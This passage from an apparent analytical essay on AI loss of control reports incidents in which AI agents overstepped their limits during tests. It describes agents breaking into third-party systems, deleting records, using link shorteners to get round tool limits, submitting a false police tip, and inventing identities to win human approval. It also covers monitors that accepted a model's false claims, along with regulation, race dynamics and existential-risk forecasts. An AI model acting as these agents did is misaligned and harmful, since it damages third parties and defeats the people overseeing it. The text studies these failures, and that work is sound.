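| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used a leaked password or key to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
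| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Decided it was on a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Had tried to abandon the task and been unable to |

Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 records of earlier tests. That search missed some records, so the January incident involving Opus 4.6 was not discovered until August. The company then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

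In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were simulated. It withdrew this explanation in September, conceding that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It instead blamed recklessness in pursuit of the task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

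The change resulted from an experiment in which Anthropic restarted the models from points partway through the original runs and edited the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the targets were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly affected what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded much better, going ahead with the attack far less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. The internal model, which had originally stopped of its own accord, carried on with the attack in most of the repeats, so its good conduct the first time may have been luck.

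The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar trouble in its own tests, although it had left internet access on deliberately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AAP, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human to approve it. AISI found no real-world harm and has since stopped giving agents internet access by default in these tests.

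All of these were hacking exercises, so one might hope that agents doing office work would behave better. Anthropic's next disclosure makes that harder to believe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, grouped the cases into four types:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
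- getting round a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. According to a Korean developers' forum's summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the cases described in detail arose in tasks such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that the model could not finish the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The company thought that clearer instructions might have prevented some cases, but acknowledged that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

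Anthropic judged that these cases did minimal damage and were much less severe than the earlier ones. In one case, in July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two months it took to detect and report the error unacceptable.

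### Early escapes or over-persistent software

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. According to a blog summary, Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026), the report judges that current systems lack the capabilities for this but are improving in relevant areas. The report also warns, according to Inside Privacy, that agents' autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before harm occurs. It came out on 3 February, before either company had disclosed these incidents. At METR's rate, time horizons have grown about sixfold since then.

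None of the incidents meets the report's definition. The developers could still stop the models, retrain them and cut off their internet access. Anthropic cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations. The dispute is about whether the incidents are early, weak forms of what the report defines.

Mythos 5's conduct is the best evidence that they are. It continued as the signs of real harm grew clearer, and when questioned, it was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. The invented identities in AISI's test are also stronger evidence than a bypassed paywall, because they were meant to get past a human check.

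Anthropic, however, found no sign in its own four incidents that a model had pursued goals beyond its task, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. Elsewhere, it reserves the term "agentic misalignment" for a model that pursues "its own motivation" against a user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model. An agent that breaks into a database because it was told to find a flag is still pursuing its assigned task. Anthropic is judging its own product, but it has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, with access to Anthropic's records and staff.

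Anthropic has also reduced the problem. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In a simulated repeat of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

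But a figure of 30 per cent suggests that the problem has not been fully fixed. An engineer can fix an ordinary bug by finding the faulty line and changing it, but Anthropic searched its training data and could not find a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It also found that one kind of monitor, which reads what a model writes while working, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated.

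Incident counts can't establish how often AI agents act outside their instructions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 of which come from the reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. That share probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how badly its models behave.

The two readings are also more similar than they sound. Omohundro's argument applies to any machine that treats whatever stands between it and its goal as a problem to solve, even if it has no desire to survive. That describes over-persistent software quite well. In most of these cases the obstacle was a fee, a missing password or a limit on a tool. Nobody knows how readily an agent would treat a person trying to stop it the same way.

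A developer could test whether agents resist correction or only persist when limits are vague by giving them long tasks in ordinary internal work and sending unmistakable orders to stop at random moments, including just before the end. If vague limits are the only problem, agents should obey whatever the task, and more capable ones should obey at least as reliably. If some agents stall, hide what they are doing or arrange to continue elsewhere, and do so more often when they believe nobody is watching, the comparison with escape is justified. Mythos 5 eventually backed down when faced with unambiguous evidence, which supports the milder explanation, but only weakly, because evidence about a target is different from an order to stop.

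Such a trial would have to be large. If agents obeyed all of 1,000 orders to stop, the true rate of disobedience could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A company that had to stop 10,000 runs a day might then see up to 30 refusals daily. The agents would also have to believe the orders were real, given Højmark and colleagues' warning about models that recognise tests. Some of the trials should take place in sealed environments where disobedience would succeed, because an agent that weighs up the outcomes and expects disobedience to fail has good reason to obey.

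## Why companies and governments may fail to correct these systems

An AI system that obeys every order to stop can still do harm if nobody gives the order. Tristan Harris blames competition for this. In The Singju Post's transcript, he calls "the arms race dynamic" the only story about AI that matters, and he traces to it everything from the theft of intellectual property to chatbots that make people dependent on them. He attributes too much to competition, since a company with no rivals would also save money by not paying authors. But competition, unlike greed alone, can lead companies to abandon a precaution that all of them would rather keep.

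### Two firms and a costly restraint

Suppose two firms, A and B, run similar social media platforms. Each can restrain its feed, for example by giving less weight to angry replies, but its users would then spend somewhat less time viewing. The table gives invented yearly profits, with A's first.

| | B restrains its feed | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains its feed | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| A does not | 13, 6 | 8, 8 |

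Suppose two competing platforms, A and B, each decide whether to make their feeds less absorbing. If both do, each earns a profit of 10. If only one does, some of its users move to the other platform, and it earns 6 while its competitor earns 13. If neither does, each earns 8. Each platform earns more without restraint whatever the other does, so both abandon it and earn 8 rather than 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The managers may know about the harm and regret it, but one who kept the restraint alone would have to explain to shareholders why profits had fallen to 6.

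A fine for not restraining a feed will lead both firms to restrain theirs if it is larger than 3, the most a firm can gain by not doing so. With a fine of 2.5, one firm would restrain its feed, while the other would pay the fine and still come out ahead with 10.5. The fine also has to be likely and prompt. If regulators punish only one breach in four, it must exceed 12. If it takes three years to arrive, the firm has already gained 9.

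A rule that bound both firms would raise each one's profit from 8 to 10. A company can therefore sincerely ask for regulation while still doing what it wants regulators to forbid. But a rule that bound only firm A would lower A's profit to 6, so companies have good reason to object to national rules that don't apply to foreign rivals.

Customers can have the same effect as a fine. If people who value restraint add 4 to the profits of any firm that practises it, a firm with a restrained rival earns 14 by showing restraint and 13 by abandoning it. With an unrestrained rival, it earns 10 and 8 respectively. This works only if customers can tell which firms are restrained.

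Firms also face the same choice every year. Suppose each of two firms keeps its restraint until the other gives it up, and then gives it up for good. The firm that gives it up first gains 3 extra this year and loses 2 in every later year. If it discounts each later year by the factor γ, the later losses total 2γ ÷ (1 − γ), which is more than 3 when γ is above 0.6. A company that expects to exist for decades should easily meet that condition, so it should keep its restraint as long as it can see what its rival is doing. This reasoning fails if a one-year lead could decide the market permanently, as some people in AI believe it could.

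The table leaves out harm to the public. If each firm earned 11 without restraint instead of 8, the firms would have no dilemma and would oppose any rule requiring restraint, but the public would be just as badly off. A company's refusal to correct its feed is therefore not by itself evidence that competition made it refuse.

### What Meta rejected and what it kept

Leaked documents record several occasions when Facebook's staff found a way to restrain the feed. One was the limit on reshared posts that Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend. Another is described in the New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020). Facebook had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and found that they were more likely to judge widely seen posts bad. Its engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would judge bad, and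 ranked those posts lower. In a test, people saw fewer of them but also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker penalty, which left more of the objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce visits. Managers approved the weaker version.

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article, reports that Facebook began counting an angry-face reaction as five likes in 2017. Facebook's own researchers found that posts with many angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation. In September 2020, the company cut the reaction's weight to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and they were as active as before.

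The dilemma cannot explain why that took three years, because restraint that does a company no harm gives its rivals no advantage. Uncertainty and internal argument are more likely reasons. The test of posts that were "bad for the world" fits the dilemma better, though managers who protect the number of visits could be worried about rivals or simply about revenue. Restraint may not always reduce viewing time, as Stray and colleagues found on X.

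Facebook could change its feed quickly when it chose to. After the November 2020 US election, according to the New York Times, it gave much more weight to an internal score for the quality of news publishers, which raised mainstream outlets in the feed and lowered hyperpartisan ones. Some employees asked to keep the change, but executives replied that it had always been temporary. By 6 January 2021, when a crowd attacked the US Capitol, the company had relaxed many of its emergency measures. It restored some of them that day.

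Meta kept a few restraints for longer, such as not recommending political groups. But in January 2025 it announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and show people more political posts again. Donald Trump was about to take office, and his party had long accused the company of censorship, so commercial rivalry was probably not the main reason. Companies can drop voluntary restraints like these when their managers find them inconvenient.

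### Regulators and courts

The European Union has gone furthest in trying to force companies to show restraint. Its 2022 Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their design creates. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company that breaks the law up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

| Case | Opened | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
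| X, transparency | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025; X appealed |
| TikTok, addictive design | February 2024 | Preliminary finding, February 2026 |
| TikTok, "rabbit holes" | February 2024 | Preliminary finding, November 2026 |
| Meta, tools for reporting illegal content | April 2024 | Binding commitments, November 2026 |
| Meta, scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary finding, December 2026 |
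| Meta, addictive design | May 2024 | Preliminary finding, July 2026 |

The fine on X, the first under the EU's Digital Services Act, came two years after the case opened. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, lists three breaches. The blue tick misled users about which accounts X had checked, and the other two concerned X's records of advertisements and researchers' access to data. X has appealed to the EU's General Court, according to CADE Project's *EU DSA fine against X heads to court in key test case*. Better access to data would help outsiders study what the feed does, but none of the three breaches concerned how X ranks posts.

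The November finding against TikTok does concern ranking. The Commission objects that the more a user watches videos about sadness or weight loss, the more of them the feed supplies. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials described the case as the first in which an EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations and, as far as they knew, the first in the world. According to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, they want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time to choose videos and give more weight to preferences that users state explicitly. This would replace the proxy objective itself. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can still contest them before any final decision.

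The European Commission wants something similar from Meta. Its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) says the company should turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks, and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". It also says Meta's time-management tools for teenagers are easy to dismiss and do not meaningfully reduce use. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the finding's legal basis is contestable and that the finding makes more sense as strategy and symbolism. If the courts agree, the most ambitious demands may fail.

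Meta has agreed to an easier change and thereby avoided a fine. Within four months, users in the EU will be able to reach the tools for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of the present 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvement superficial and notes that other problems remain, including unjustified account suspensions. The change is still a real gain for anyone trying to report a threat, and it requires very little of Meta.

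Meta earns money from scam advertisements, which gives it a reason not to remove them. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the risk "remained largely unchanged" over the company's first four annual risk assessments. *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (2025), by Jeff Horwitz of Reuters, describes internal company documents. According to one, the legally riskiest scam advertisements brought in an estimated $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any regulatory settlement over them would cost. Meta said the documents gave a selective picture. They concern advertising, not the ranking of posts, but they are unusually direct evidence that somebody at the company had compared the profits with the likely penalty.

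The EU's maximum fine is high enough to change that calculation. Six per cent of Meta's turnover, which was about $200 billion in 2025, would be about $12 billion. That is roughly twenty months of those earnings, and EU law covers only the European part of them. The threat is weaker than this suggests because a fine is uncertain and slow to arrive. The Commission opened both the scam and the addictive-design cases in spring 2024 and has decided neither. Some of this delay is necessary for a fair procedure, since the Commission has to let companies see the evidence and reply, and a hurried decision might not survive an appeal. But a platform can redesign its feed several times while a case is open.

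In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their apps and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said they had addicted her as a child. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. The companies said they would appeal. Meta takes in $6 million about every 15 minutes, but thousands of similar claims were pending, and a thousand such awards would cost $6 billion. Neither jury ordered a change to a feed, but the threat of further verdicts might lead companies to make one, since changing the design can reduce their future liability.

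Australia chose to restrict young people's access to social media. Since 10 December 2025, large platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, announced in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, nearly two for every Australian aged 8 to 15. Because the rule covers all the big platforms, none of them loses its young users to another. But the count doesn't show how many children opened new accounts, or whether they are happier. The rule also doesn't change how platforms rank content for users aged 16 and over.

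### AI laboratories that held back

AI companies describe the dilemma more openly than social media companies did. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" can worsen the dangers of AI, and called for slower progress in capabilities. According to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. Rivals who would each earn 10 if they all slowed down and 8 if none did should be expected to agree that everyone ought to slow down, since they lose nothing by saying so.

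At least one AI company has given up a planned release over safety concerns. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

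OpenAI dropped a nearly finished product after its own tests found a fault, which is how control should work. But the safe decision was also good for sales, because businesses do not want to pay for an agent that exceeds its permissions, especially after the summer's incidents. OpenAI also had a replacement on sale within weeks, so the case does not show how long the company would have been willing to wait for one.

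In November, Anthropic delayed a model's pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from text, by at least six weeks. Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei's main reasons were better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the file of numbers that a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

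The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, came to a different view. In its simulation, described by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Anthropic's delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6 per cent of the delay's length. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep looking for better methods in November and December and use whatever they find in the run that starts in January.

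Amodei also announced a waiting period. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, and he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of every company. These waits slow the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, so the simulation gives them more effect:

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
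|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures for the longer wait are generous, because they assume it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. All the figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they come from a group that wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. They also measure only time. If Anthropic uses its six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay may be worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrive on nearly the same day. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would slow its capabilities work more than the six weeks alone would.

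Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter. One morning's trading in a volatile new stock is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that shareholders expected the restraint to cost them much.

Amodei argues that restraint can even benefit a company. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "race to the top". The benefit corresponds to the 4 that loyal customers added in the example, and it is plausible in a business where a few hundred researchers can choose their employer. However, the evidence is his own recollection, and he concedes that the approach works best for the leading company, whose progress also speeds up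 everyone else.

Amodei's critics reply that nobody can hold Anthropic to any of this. When the company made temporary changes of pace earlier in the autumn, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of his company to bank supervision, but Karpf answers that bank supervision works only because the government can impose serious penalties.

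The cases so far fit the critics' account better than the claim that control is already reliable. OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown that they can stop without a court order, which is more than a fatalist would have predicted. But neither has accepted a delay long enough to lose its place to a rival. The test in the two-firm example is whether one company would settle for 6 while the other took 13. A six-week delay in a research programme that never paused is a much smaller sacrifice.

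### The dispute over American legislation

A law binding every American laboratory would remove much of the domestic dilemma, so both sides have focused on what it should contain. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

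Amodei's November essay goes further than the leaked draft on the first two points. It proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. It would also let the government block releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process. The remaining principles are mandatory risk assessments, resident outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access, the waiting period, and a general power to pace progress. Anthropic could still lobby for a weaker bill than the essay proposes, but publicity evidently changed its public position within six weeks.

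A company in a prisoner's dilemma gains from a rule that binds its rivals, and gains more if it can write the rule to suit itself. Amodei's support for regulation is therefore consistent with both sincere alarm and self-interest, and the text is better judged by its details than by his motive. Lifland supports the tests, the risk assessments and the evaluators. He accepts that officials would make contested judgements about which models to block, but prefers that to leaving the companies to judge themselves.

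### Talks between the United States and China

An American law would still bind only American companies. Amodei estimates that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he rejects a halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland believes that making the technology safe will take many years of slower progress. If he is right, the US lead is too short for that work. He would have the United States pause immediately to show China that it was serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as competition with China allowed. The two men therefore disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take, and domestic rules might be enough if it takes only a year.

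Any such agreement would need proof that each side was keeping to it. Anthropic had earlier suggested a global mechanism for slowing down, and said that all the leading laboratories would have to join and have a credible way to show they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The company cited treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model, but missiles are easier to count than training runs, which look much like any other use of a data centre. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think Anthropic's call was genuine.

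The United States and China have started to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and the Chinese account said that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement mentioned this.

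None of this limits what either country may build. The incident channel is the most practical result, because rivals can keep restraining themselves only if each has some idea of what the other is doing. Its value will depend on companies noticing and reporting their own accidents much sooner than OpenAI did in the Medicare case.

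## How loss of control could become a civilisational catastrophe

An AI system that companies and governments fail to correct would not necessarily end civilisation, because the possible harms differ enormously in scale. Serious harm can include mass killing in one country, but leaves most of the world's societies working. Catastrophic harm disables societies across much of the world, although survivors could rebuild them. Existential harm means that people die out or permanently lose the power to shape their own future.

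The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two routes to existential harm. On the decisive route, a single superintelligent system causes one overwhelming event. On the accumulative route, many different AI systems cause smaller harms that interact and weaken society, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this with climate change, in which no single emission matters much. She recommends central control of the most advanced AI, much like the control of nuclear weapons, to guard against the decisive route. For the accumulative route, she recommends a network of bodies that monitor separate sectors and share their findings.

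### The decisive route

The best-known case for the decisive route is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California. "It" is a superintelligence, a system better than the best people at almost every mental task. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, so they cannot choose exactly what a system will pursue.
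2. A superintelligence grown this way would pursue things that people do not want.
3. It would get more of them by taking the energy and materials that people need, and by stopping anyone who might interfere.
4. It would succeed, because it would be better than people at planning, science and persuasion.
5. People would get no second attempt, because the first failure would kill them.

The first premise is close to a plain fact. Anthropic, for example, could not trace Mythos 5's biased reasoning to a single cause. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, dispute the conclusion drawn from this premise. They think that models are hard to understand because they are complex, and that this does not prove they have a strategy of their own. They are right that not knowing what a system will pursue does not show that it will pursue something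 terrible.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. They argue that training likewise produces preferences that match the developer's aims only in familiar conditions. The comparison is suggestive, but developers, unlike evolution, can test a model and retrain it. How much this helps depends on whether tests of weaker systems show what a stronger one would do.

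The third premise relies on Omohundro's argument that capable systems resist correction, so it shares that argument's least certain assumption, that the system consistently pursues a goal.

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, disputes the fourth premise in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026). He grants that a misaligned superintelligence is possible but doubts that it could kill everyone. Kaveh argues that the physical world is different from chess, where a player can be sure of losing to a much stronger opponent without knowing how. Moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, he argues, and somebody would notice the preparations for a worldwide attack. He mainly criticises a scenario in which an AI called Consensus-1 kills humanity in 2030 to make room for factories and solar panels.

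His objection is strongest against the date. Preparations need not be secret if governments and investors are paying for the factories because they want growth. But he is right that superior intelligence does not by itself guarantee success. An attack that killed a large part of humanity and then failed would be catastrophic but not existential, and, contrary to the fifth premise, the survivors would get a second attempt.

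The certainty in the book's title is justified only if every step of the argument is nearly certain. Suppose a reader accepts the first premise and gives each of the other four a 90 per cent chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The chance that all of them hold is then 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. At 70 per cent each it is 24 per cent, and at 50 per cent each about 6 per cent. A critic can therefore reject the title's certainty and still conclude that the risk is higher than anyone would accept from a power station.

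### How soon someone might build it

Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion is conditional, so its urgency depends on how close anyone is to building a superintelligence. The most discussed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, whose scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is the one Kaveh criticises. According to a later note on the scenario, its writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, but the date by which they gave it even odds of arriving was somewhat later.

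In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates for AI milestones had moved only slightly earlier and that they were somewhat more confident in them. They changed their minds within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone for research than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The group gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

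Its biggest piece of evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The forecasters infer from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive forecast in August had given that result less than a 4 per cent chance.

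They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

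The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of them depend heavily on data from one company. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other laboratories' models, as Lorica notes. If AI caused 80 per cent of that smaller acceleration, it would account for a speed-up of about 1.3 times, not 1.7.

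Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, withdrew his earlier support for the view that AI explains most of the acceleration. He thinks Anthropic has probably also given its researchers much more computing power for experiments. By one model, doubling the growth rate of that computing power would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI. He also distrusts the employees' estimates, which came from informal polls on Slack and reached 12-fold in October. Even a seven-fold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather dismiss 98 per cent of its researchers than give up its best models.

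OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind. The median researcher would give up 40 per cent of the team's staff to keep the latest AI rather than go back to an older model, GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies each person works only about 1.3 times as fast with the latest AI as with GPT-5.2. This figure understates the total speed-up from AI because it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

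His more basic objection is that automating AI research might not lead quickly to superintelligence, because AI might also need data from medicine, business and other fields that takes time to collect. METR's report has no bearing on this. Others have become more alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause.

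The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that claims about superintelligence combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about its speed and scale. METR's report is fairly good evidence of the direction, since AI is helping to build better AI, but much weaker evidence for any date. It isn't evidence about what a superintelligence would pursue or whether it could defeat humanity, so people who reject Yudkowsky and Soares's second or fourth premise have no reason to change their minds because the forecast has changed.

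### How people could lose influence gradually

The accumulative route requires neither superintelligence nor a hostile plan. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well at present partly because people vote and shop, but mainly because these institutions depend on people to function. AI could remove that dependence, according to the paper.

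In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, a share that has stayed stable for over a century. People spend their wages, so companies make what people want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and workers moved to other jobs. AI might do those other jobs better than people too. Wages would then disappear, and companies would increasingly serve whoever still had money, including other automated companies. A firm that insisted on human decisions would lose to faster rivals, and young people would have less reason to train for work they expected machines to take over.

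Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, spread and read material could sustain such an ideology without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the mild example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative personality called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their articles became training data, and later models from other companies could easily take on the same personality.

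A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax, 80 from people's wages and spending and 20 from automated companies. A strike that halves what people pay costs it 40 units. If automation reduces people's share to 10 units and raises the companies' share to 90, the same strike costs it 5. Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with "rentier" states, which get their income from oil or similar sources and can ignore their citizens. Automating the police and army would also remove a final safeguard, because human police and soldiers sometimes refuse orders.

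These changes could reinforce one another. Automated companies could use their wealth to lobby governments and influence public opinion in favour of more automation, as tobacco companies once did to protect cigarettes. Attempts to limit the harm can also backfire. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can afford food, but economic power shifts from them to the state. If it regulates AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains more control over what they hear.

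In a milder outcome, people might stay prosperous while losing their influence over the economy and government. This would still be existential harm if the loss were permanent. In the worst case, automated industries would outbid people for land and energy until they could not afford to live.

### Whether ownership, voting and law would hold

People could still live on income from machines they own, as shareholders and pensioners partly live on investment income today. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership or redistribution could keep people comfortable, but doubt that it would preserve their influence once AI systems made most investment decisions. Ownership would also not help those who own little, unless the state stepped in. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes displaced workers who cannot afford the basics, and concludes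 that much of the protection would have to come late in the process, by ensuring that people's needs are met.

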